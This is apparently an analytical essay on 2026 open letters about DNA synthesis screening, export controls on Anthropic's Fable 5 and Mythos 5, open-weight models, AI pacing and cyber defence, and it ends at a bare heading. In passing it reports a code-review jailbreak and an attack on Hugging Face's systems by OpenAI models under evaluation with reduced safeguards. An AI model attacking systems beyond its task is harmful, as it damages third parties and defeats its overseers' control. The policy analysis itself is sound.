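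Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 had passed by 12 November, when NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* appeared. NTI wanted the sponsors to merge the two bills into one and aim to have it enacted early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them unless Congress passes them in December.

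The White House acted first, issuing a national screening policy on 5 November 2026 for anyone who buys synthetic DNA or RNA with federal life sciences funding. Buyers must use approved suppliers, and a supplier qualifies only if it screens orders with systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

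| What the letter's signatories wanted | What the November policy provides |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders and customers | Yes, for orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) |
| Rules for synthesis machines as well | Yes: new machines must refuse jobs that a verified system has not authorised |
| Records of orders | Yes, for at least eight years |
| A duty across the United States | No: it covers only purchases by recipients of federal funds |
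| A law | No: a later president can revise the policy |

Two signatories of the letter, Drew Endy of Stanford and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy with reservations, as 王 reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal Science. Endy thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Esvelt found some of the wording vague and worried about orders too short for the rules to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the rules do not apply to machines already in laboratories and that DNA synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen.

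Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, called the policy a big step but warned that advances in biology and AI could make screening less dependable than they had hoped. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit whose co-founders signed the letter.

### Did the DNA letter have any effect?

The signatories have not got the law they asked for. The November policy matches much of what they wanted sellers to do, but the government had planned it long before they wrote. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that on 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the previous screening framework. The new version was due that August but came 15 months late, and the letter may have helped to revive it.

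The Senate bill also preceded the letter by four months. The letter might have helped the sponsors of the House bill, which appeared twelve weeks later, but the only evidence for that is the order of events. NSCEB (2026), a congressional advisory commission on biotechnology, promoted the letter in its June newsletter. But the commission had published its own recommendations in April 2025, and S. 3741 already reflected one of them.

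Hopkins attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, support from industry, and biosecurity incidents. With so many causes, the letter itself probably contributed little. It may have helped the bills' sponsors most by showing that the companies facing the new duty wanted it.

### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its sister model, Mythos 5, had stronger cyber abilities, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order that barred foreign nationals from both models. The order came ten days after an executive order on advanced AI and security.

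Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Dean Ball, a former White House official, concluded that users would have to prove their citizenship, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic instead disabled both models for every customer, which it described as the only way to be sure of complying.

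The government cited national security but did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could detect them too. It had no evidence of a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

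Administration officials believed that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to a problem raised by researchers at Amazon, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to people involved, described a dispute over how serious the findings were. Outsiders did not have the order or Amazon's report, so they could not judge who was right.

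### The cybersecurity leaders' case

Stamos led the response, an open letter titled *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, dated Sunday 14 June and addressed to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by that evening, and Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026) reported more than 50 the next day. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives. The signatories included security leaders at Adobe and Zoom, an Nvidia researcher, and Sophos's chief technology officer, John Peterson.

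They argued that the technique behind the order was ordinary code review, which defenders use every day to find and repair flaws. They said Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at this work, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could produce similar results. In their view, the controls therefore took a tool away from defenders without denying attackers much. They also said that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably had better models in private.

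Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, objected that the letter's claims contradicted each other. The claims are in tension. If GPT-5.5 does the same job, defenders can switch to it and lose little. If losing Fable and Mythos leaves defenders badly exposed, those models must be better than the alternatives, and attackers would benefit from them too. Joshua Saxe, a signatory and chief technology officer of Abundant Security, told Reuters that Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs, but only an incremental advance. If he is right, the controls did some harm to defenders and prevented some harm by attackers, and the signatories had no measurements to show which was larger.

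The comparison with other models was also stronger for Fable than for Mythos. Stamos told Axios that Fable could write a proof of concept, a short demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. The signatories still wanted the government to lift the controls on both. Another security specialist, Davi Ottenheimer, also opposed the controls but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

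The signatories had a stronger case when they criticised the procedure. They wanted AI rules to be based on scientific evidence, made democratically and applied openly to everyone. A secret order against one company met none of those standards, regardless of what the models could do.

### Why the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, and he could change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Customers got Fable back on 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

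Lutnick lifted the controls, which was almost exactly the main request, but he did so in return for promises, whereas the signatories saw no real risk that could justify the controls. DW reported that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic had also added safeguards against the technique that Amazon's researchers found.

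The signatories' broader request for open and consistent rules failed. Officials soon made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described two months of such decisions, made with few rules and little transparency.

Talks between Anthropic and the government probably explain the reversal. Anthropic announced on 12 June, two days before the letter appeared, that it was trying to restore access. An administration official told Reuters that senior Anthropic staff would meet Commerce officials on 15 June, the day after the letter appeared. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited "significant progress" to Anthropic's work with the government, Fortune reported. Four days later his department withdrew the restrictions entirely, citing a new evaluation of the risk that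 the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Lutnick had a reason to prefer that explanation, since a minister who reverses a decision would rather announce a concession from the company than admit that his critics were right. His failure to credit the signatories is therefore weak evidence that they had no effect. The order in which access returned does not show that they had one, either. American cybersecurity firms were among the first to get Mythos 5 back, and the signatories had stressed the needs of defenders, but Anthropic had already been limiting Mythos models to vetted organisations before the controls, so officials could have restored that arrangement without prompting. The letter may have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks or ended the controls a few days sooner,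 but there is no good evidence that it did more.

### Does a single checkable demand help?

A precise demand makes it much easier to see whether a government complied. The controls on Fable, for example, were in force on 29 June and gone on 1 July. The DNA letter's signatories wanted a law within the session, so if Congress passes nothing before January, it will clearly have refused or neglected the request.

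Precision does much less to show why a government complied. Take some invented numbers. Suppose the Commerce Department had an 80% chance of lifting the controls within three weeks without the letter and an 85% chance with it. In 100 such cases with a letter, the controls would end in 85, and in 80 of those they would have ended anyway. The letter would deserve the credit in only 5 of the 85 successes, or about 6%. Now suppose that Congress had a 5% chance of passing a DNA law in 2026 without the letter and a 10% chance with it. If the law passed, the letter would deserve the credit in half of such cases. Both letters raise the chance of success by five percentage points, but success is far better evidence of influence when it was unlikely to begin with. (The calculation assumes that a letter never makes success less likely.)

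Counting successful letters can overstate their influence. Organisers who want a quick result have reason to choose a measure that officials are already considering, and such letters will often succeed without having changed anything. The cybersecurity leaders made their request when Anthropic was already negotiating for the same outcome. The DNA signatories asked for a measure that was already the subject of a Senate bill and an overdue White House policy.

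When a request is narrow, researchers at least know which documents to look for. The June signatories might be able to claim credit for the screening policy's eight-year rule on records if officials added it in July, but not if a May 2026 draft already contained it. For the export controls, the most useful evidence would be Commerce Department correspondence from 14 to 26 June, which could show whether anyone used the security leaders' arguments when deciding to let Mythos 5 return.

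## July 2026: companies defend open-weight models and employees ask for a way to slow AI

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter asking the US government not to restrict AI models that anyone can download. Four days later, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government to support work on ways to slow AI development. OpenAI signed the first letter as a company and endorsed the second.

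Both letters followed an attack on the systems of Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was evaluating. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and was among the first to sign the letter defending them.

### The threat to open-weight models

In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, and that the office of the US Trade Representative regarded Chinese distillation (training a model on another company's outputs) as theft of intellectual property. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reported that the administration was considering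 a ban on Chinese open models. Sanctions against Chinese laboratories were also possible, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). These were reports of private discussions, so the companies defending open-weight models were trying to stop a measure that officials had not yet proposed in public.

The original version of their letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Palantir and the security company CrowdStrike. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's updated copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories wanted the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared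 datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They did not explain when a restriction would stop being premature. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, pointed out that they wrote about American competitiveness without mentioning China or Moonshot.

The signatories conceded that open weights carry risks, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it and modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI and defenders therefore need models of comparable strength. They also said closed models are not safe by default, since intruders can break into them and outsiders cannot detect some of their failures. In their view, relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", whereas many researchers can study an open model,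 find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

Hugging Face's experience that month supports part of this argument. Closed commercial models refused to help the company analyse records of the attack, so it used open models it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A defender who controls the model does not depend on the seller's rules about hacking. However, a trusted access programme might also have solved this problem, and the episode does not show how much open models help attackers.

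The signatories' comparison with open-source software is less convincing. They wrote that openness had made software more secure because many people could find and repair its flaws. That works when users, such as hospitals, want to install the repaired version, but a criminal who runs a model with weak safeguards wants to keep it, and can do so even after the developer releases a safer one.

### Distillation and the late signatories

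Distillation lets a company build a strong model much more cheaply than it could from scratch. The signatories called it a widely used technique and warned officials not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a legitimate concern and wanted the government to address them through targeted legal and commercial measures. But they did not explain how to tell lawful from unlawful distillation, which is the main question for a company that accuses a rival of copying its model.

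That gap probably made it easier for OpenAI to sign. OpenAI had warned against distillation, and on 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined over the weekend of 25 and 26 July. Signing was not a complete reversal for OpenAI, because its spokesperson had already told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework to evaluate models.

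Forlini doubted that democracy and American leadership were the companies' real motives. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones, and its president, Michele Catasta, said that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". OpenAI's interest is less obvious, because a ban on Chinese open models would have removed some cheap competitors. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared that the government would decide which models companies may offer. It had reason to, since officials had delayed its GPT-5.6 a few weeks earlier.

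### Anthropic's separate reply

Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

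Amodei argued that the reported ban on American firms' use of published models would not address the two dangers that worried him most. The first was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. The ban would not stop this because the government could train such a model in secret. The second was that someone would use a powerful model for a cyber or biological attack, and the attackers were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition.

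Amodei wanted three measures instead:

- tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, with a crackdown on smuggling;
- action against industrial-scale distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier;
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

He agreed with the signatories that open models widen access, increase competition for some uses and give customers more control. He also accepted their proposal for targeted measures on distillation. He mainly disagreed with their claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a dangerous virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions case by case.

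This is a better answer for biology than for computer security, where a defender with a good model can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. Amodei's proposed tests could also restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model fails a test after release, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. An open model has to pass before publication, because its developer can't reliably do either afterwards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cyber security concerns credible but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies and would not keep dangerous abilities from sophisticated attackers.

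The signatories appear to have got the main thing they wanted. In September 2026, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that the government had taken no steps against Chinese open-weight models after "significant pushback from domestic tech companies". Officials had also exempted those models from the government's new testing procedure.

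The letter plausibly had some influence, since the companies objected to a reported plan to restrict open models before officials had committed to it. But Sacks already supported open weights from inside the White House, and the signatories could also make their case in private. The think tank credits the companies' resistance as a whole and does not isolate the letter's effect.

### The text of *Pacing the Frontier*

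The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, is about 150 words long. It begins by saying that AI could make the future much better but that this is "not guaranteed". It does not mention extinction, which the laboratory heads had mentioned in 2023.

They then wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". This could lead to what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors, and each generation may arrive sooner than the last. The signatories thought it hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress, but they saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They had some evidence that automation was under way, since Anthropic had disclosed on 4 June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's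 internal code, as Axios reported. Writing code is only part of research, so the figure does not mean that 80% of the research was automated.

In the next sentence, the signatories write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They are asking for an option they have not yet decided to use, and "may" leaves open whether they will ever need it.

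The signatories said they were asking a government because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, as in the two-company example, and because the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of the whole field. They did not name any such tools. Technical tools would presumably let outsiders check what a company is training, and governance tools would be the agreements and institutions that set and enforce a limit.

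They then asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". They did not ask any company to slow down, or ask the government to make one do so. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Some news coverage missed the distinction. ABC7 Los Angeles ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), although the article quoted the request correctly.

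Several people suggested what the tools might be. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with more openness inside the United States about what companies are training and using internally. His colleague Dean Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Tim Fist recommended building the government's capacity to monitor AI and enforcing export controls on chips. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Fist's comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

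Mowshowitz also points to work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, which found that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if its developer reports enough information. An inspector could, in principle, repeat a sample of a company's declared calculations and check that the results match. This would catch false reports about declared computing but would not reveal a training run hidden in another data centre.

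Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 14 July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also suggested an industry-funded body, under federal oversight, that would test models before release. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to stop a dangerous release. Either body could delay the release of a single model, but the signatories were mainly concerned with how fast companies developed new models internally, which neither body would control.

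### How many employees signed?

The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison counted them. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

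On the evening of 28 July, the AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed. He searched the statement's web page for each company's name and divided the number of matches by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures counted by Trask | Employees according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
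| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These percentages are rough because LinkedIn's totals can include people who left without updating their profiles and miss employees who have no profile. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so the total of 10,219 covers only part of the company, apparently Google DeepMind, but the signatories listed under Google include people who work in its cloud and hardware businesses. The share for DeepMind alone is therefore probably lower than 1.9%, and the share for the whole of Google is far lower.

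Trask's signature counts may also be slightly too high, because the page repeats the employer's name beside each signatory's comment. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved the same day has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Some of the difference could come from people who signed later that day.

Anthropic's lead does not depend on these details. It supplied almost half of the signatures on the saved list, though LinkedIn shows it with about half as many employees as OpenAI. OpenAI would match Anthropic's share only if its true headcount were below 3,600, about a third of LinkedIn's figure. The low overall share is harder to interpret, because employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences, or never heard of the statement before it came out. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers had signed,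 which suggests that the organisers concentrated on them.

### What the companies did with it

Anthropic supported the petition outright and linked it to its own research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI endorsed it more cautiously, and said that the world might "at some point in the future" need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately reply.

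| Company | Letter defending open weights | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not sign; published its own reply | Endorsed it; chief executive signed |
| OpenAI | Signed after the first day | Endorsed it; chief scientist signed |
| Google | Signed after the first day | No immediate comment; head of AI safety signed |
| Meta | Signed on the first day | Declined to comment; chief scientist signed |

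Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had also helped to shape the wording, and *AI's manifesto war* attributes that help to OpenAI's researchers. The statement was therefore not simply a protest by staff against management. OpenAI employees who signed it took less of a risk than those who had contradicted the company over SB 1047 in 2024, because OpenAI had helped to write the text and then endorsed it. Signatories at Meta probably risked more. On the day the statement came out, their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

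Altman was also in Washington that week, mainly to show White House and administration officials what OpenAI's next models could do, Axios reported. He also discussed tools for pacing AI. He wanted the government to hold the tools and make the decisions through democratic processes, so that no single company would control the pace. That principle is reasonable, but it means OpenAI need not slow down until a government tells it to.

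### Was the wording too weak?

Nate Soares of MIRI, which believes that superhuman AI could kill everyone, criticised the statement clause by clause and concluded that it understated the danger. He objected first to the opening sentence. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look foolish if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

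Soares also objected to the statement's reasons for buying time. "Emerging risks" could mean that today's models sometimes break into other companies' systems, or that future ones might replace humanity. He thought readers would take it in the first sense while many signatories meant the second. He considered security measures and oversight almost useless against machines that had begun to improve themselves, and thought that mentioning them made the problem sound more manageable than it was. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research accelerates out of control. He still welcomed the statement as progress and praised its clear request for help.

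Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's version of the sentence about stopping. But he defended the organisers' choice, arguing that the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures. He wrote that the text was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", so people could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or whether anyone should slow it yet. He also defended the reference to existing work on monitoring releases. Soares read it as an attempt to pretend the companies had the situation under control, while Mowshowitz saw it as a pitch to the White House, which might be more willing to extend its own policy than to adopt a new one.

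The signatories' comments show that people with very different views could honestly ask for the same tools. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy did not favour stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

Mowshowitz is probably right that a blunter text would have attracted fewer people. But because the text is vague, its more than 1,300 signatures are good evidence only that many AI company employees want preparations for a slowdown, and do not show how many want the slowdown itself. The vagueness also makes it easy for a government to comply in name only, for example by funding one research project, calling it support for an international effort, and leaving every company's plans unchanged.

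### Fear of international control and suspicion of motives

Other critics thought the signatories wanted too much. Some feared that any international mechanism able to slow AI would become a tyranny. Mowshowitz dismissed them, saying they objected to any groundwork for cooperation. They still have a point, because inspectors who can halt a dangerous training run can also halt a harmless one, and a government could use that power against a political opponent or a foreign competitor. The signatories proposed no limits on this power. Daniel Faggella, who supported the statement, acknowledged the danger of tyranny but thought releasing uncontrollable AI was equally dangerous. He saw pacing as a course between the two.

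Some doubted that such a mechanism would include China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The signatories had tried to meet this objection by asking for an international effort, but they could not show that China would join. They argue that countries are unlikely to accept a limit if they cannot verify that others are keeping to it, so the tools for verification should be developed before there is an agreement. China may still refuse even with good verification.

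Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, questioned the signatories' good faith: "It is their company. They could just stop." Most signatories are employees who can stop only their own work. The charge is fairer for Amodei and the other executives, because even a company that cannot realistically stop alone can take smaller steps without waiting for a government. OpenAI paused training models after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic did the same after disclosing incidents of its own. Both largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a signatory, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

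Critics also suspected, as they had with earlier safety letters, that the leading companies wanted to keep newcomers out. A limit on the whole frontier could help the leading companies, since nobody could overtake them while it lasted. But it would also delay the new models those companies depend on for revenue, and a rule that applied only to the most powerful systems would not affect most startups. Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on details the signatories left out, such as whether a company that is behind would be allowed to catch up while the leaders wait.

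### The first official responses

Members of Congress were the first to link the statement to legislation. On 23 July, five days before the statement came out, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu linked the employees' statement to his bill, but a kill switch stops one dangerous system in one country, whereas the signatories wanted a way to control the speed of development across companies and countries.

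On 4 August Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed the petition and called for mandatory rules on AI in national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity. His statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), cites both the employees' warnings and the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu gave the attacks as the reason to pass his bill that year, in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). On 3 September sponsors of state AI safety laws called such incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). The incidents would probably have prompted much of this activity even without the petition.

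The signatories had hoped to build on a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which President Trump had ordered on 2 June. Officials invited companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to a review of the finished version on 4 August (Schwartz and Palazzolo, *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*). Many details remained confidential (Tucker, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026), and the administration had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether it addressed the pace of AI development. The order came eight weeks before the petition, so the framework's existence is not evidence that the petition had influence.

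The administration had argued that global AI rules would weaken the United States against China, so an international effort would have been a bigger change for it. In late August Bessent outlined an agenda for talks with China that reportedly included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which would restrict access to models without slowing their development. On 8 September he ruled out a pause, saying that the Chinese would not pause, which was also Catalini's objection.

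Chinese statements were somewhat more open to cooperation, at least in general terms. President Xi Jinping, opening the new World AI Cooperation Organization, said that AI must always remain under human control. China Central Television, the state broadcaster, distinguished real security threats from technological competition in a post, but also demanded that the United States first prove its rules worked on its own companies. Neither statement committed China to slowing AI development, but the Center for American Progress saw in them an opening for talks, which it thought the recent incidents had helped to create.

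### Can a company support both letters?

OpenAI could support both texts because neither required it to do anything. The companies opposed premature restrictions on open models, and the employees requested tools for a slowdown that might never come. It is consistent to want today's open models to remain legal and to want governments to prepare for a more dangerous period. When OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, it named the open-source community as a partner in developing the tools.

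The demands could conflict once governments tried to use those tools. Suppose the United States and China agree to halt automated AI research above a certain level for a year. If a laboratory has already published a model just below that level, anyone with enough chips can download it and continue the research. To make the halt work, governments would have to stop companies from publishing such models or control the chips needed to improve them. The signatories of the open-weights letter might well call limits on publishing premature. Chip controls would not restrict published models, but if they also limited startups and universities, they would be hard to reconcile with the signatories' request for wider access to computing power.

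Distillation creates a similar difficulty. If followers can cheaply copy much of a leader's progress, the leader loses its advantage faster when it slows down, so it has more reason to keep going. Amodei's position partly avoids this problem because it combines pacing with limits on chips and distillation. It also suits his company, which depends on selling access to closed models.

OpenAI's response to a specific bill is a better guide to its intentions than either letter. On 21 July it endorsed a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI safety. The version it endorsed lacked three provisions of a stricter version that Anthropic had backed a few weeks earlier: independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports of the results, and power for the state's attorney general to sue companies that did not comply.

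## August 2026: what the cyber defence letter asks for and who signed it

The July letters dealt with who may publish AI models and how fast companies should develop them. On 27 August 2026 OpenAI released *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a letter about the damage attackers could do with such models. It came out the day after the company published its full technical report on the Hugging Face attack, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. The signatories address requests to four groups: every organisation, security companies and their technology partners, governments, and frontier AI companies. Several companies in the last group also signed the letter.

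### A forecast of months

The signatories predict that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months as models around the world improve. They say hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet are at risk. They cite no evidence for the timing. CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* describes the timing as the signatories' own assessment, not an independent finding.

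Many essential services run old software with known flaws, and some have escaped attack only because hackers needed a lot of time to understand unfamiliar industrial systems. Experts told Axios that AI is drastically reducing that time.

US agencies have reported evidence that attackers have begun to use AI in this way. On 18 August the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main federal body for civilian cyber defence, issued a joint advisory about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery such as pumps. Attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring tools and used them to explore systems and develop their abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). At least seven US water and wastewater organisations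 had reported attacks by then, according to Turner's *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Call For Cyber Defence Push*, but it is unclear how many involved AI.

CrowdStrike, which signed the letter and sells protection against cyberattacks, reported in its annual threat report that attackers adopted 88% of newly published proof-of-concept exploits within 48 hours in the first half of 2026. A hospital that takes a month to install a patch is therefore exposed for almost the whole month. The figure doesn't show how much of the attackers' speed comes from AI, since criminals copied published exploits long before they had language models.

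The cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes) had already given a similar forecast in June, warning that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Sky News that new models were exposing more vulnerabilities rather than finding new kinds of attack (Sky News, *Tech companies write open letter calling for collective action*, 2026). His account supports "widespread" better than "sophisticated". The best evidence for sophistication is the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards. It shows what frontier models can do, but criminals may not have anything comparable for some time.

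The direction of the forecast is well supported, but its timescale of "months" is a judgement. The signatories give no figure for how fast AI-enabled attacks are growing.

### The defenders' window

The signatories believe that AI can help defenders first. They want organisations to use this period, which they call the defenders' window, to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. They do not say how long the window will last.

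The idea depends on how quickly organisations can put repairs in place, as an example with invented numbers shows. A hospital has 300 weaknesses and repairs 10 a month, so 240 will remain in six months, when attackers get much better tools. If AI helps the hospital repair 50 a month, none will be left. But AI mostly speeds up finding a flaw and writing the repair. Someone still has to test the repair, schedule it and perhaps switch off a machine that patients need. If those steps limit the hospital to 20 repairs a month, 180 weaknesses will remain after six months, however good the AI is.

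The letter's three principles follow from this assessment. The first is that current security practices will not be enough, because of unpatched software, weak passwords and other login checks, excessive permissions and overstretched security teams. Few specialists would dispute that list. The second is that more defenders should have AI with strong cyber abilities, so that people without rare expertise can do specialist work and share tested repairs. Of the three principles, this one would most increase the signatories' sales. The third is that the response should be collective and global. The signatories add that the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive", since no single company should control the future. This remark is odd in a warning about attacks, though it may have reassured companies that build or host open-weight models.

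### What the signatories want from companies

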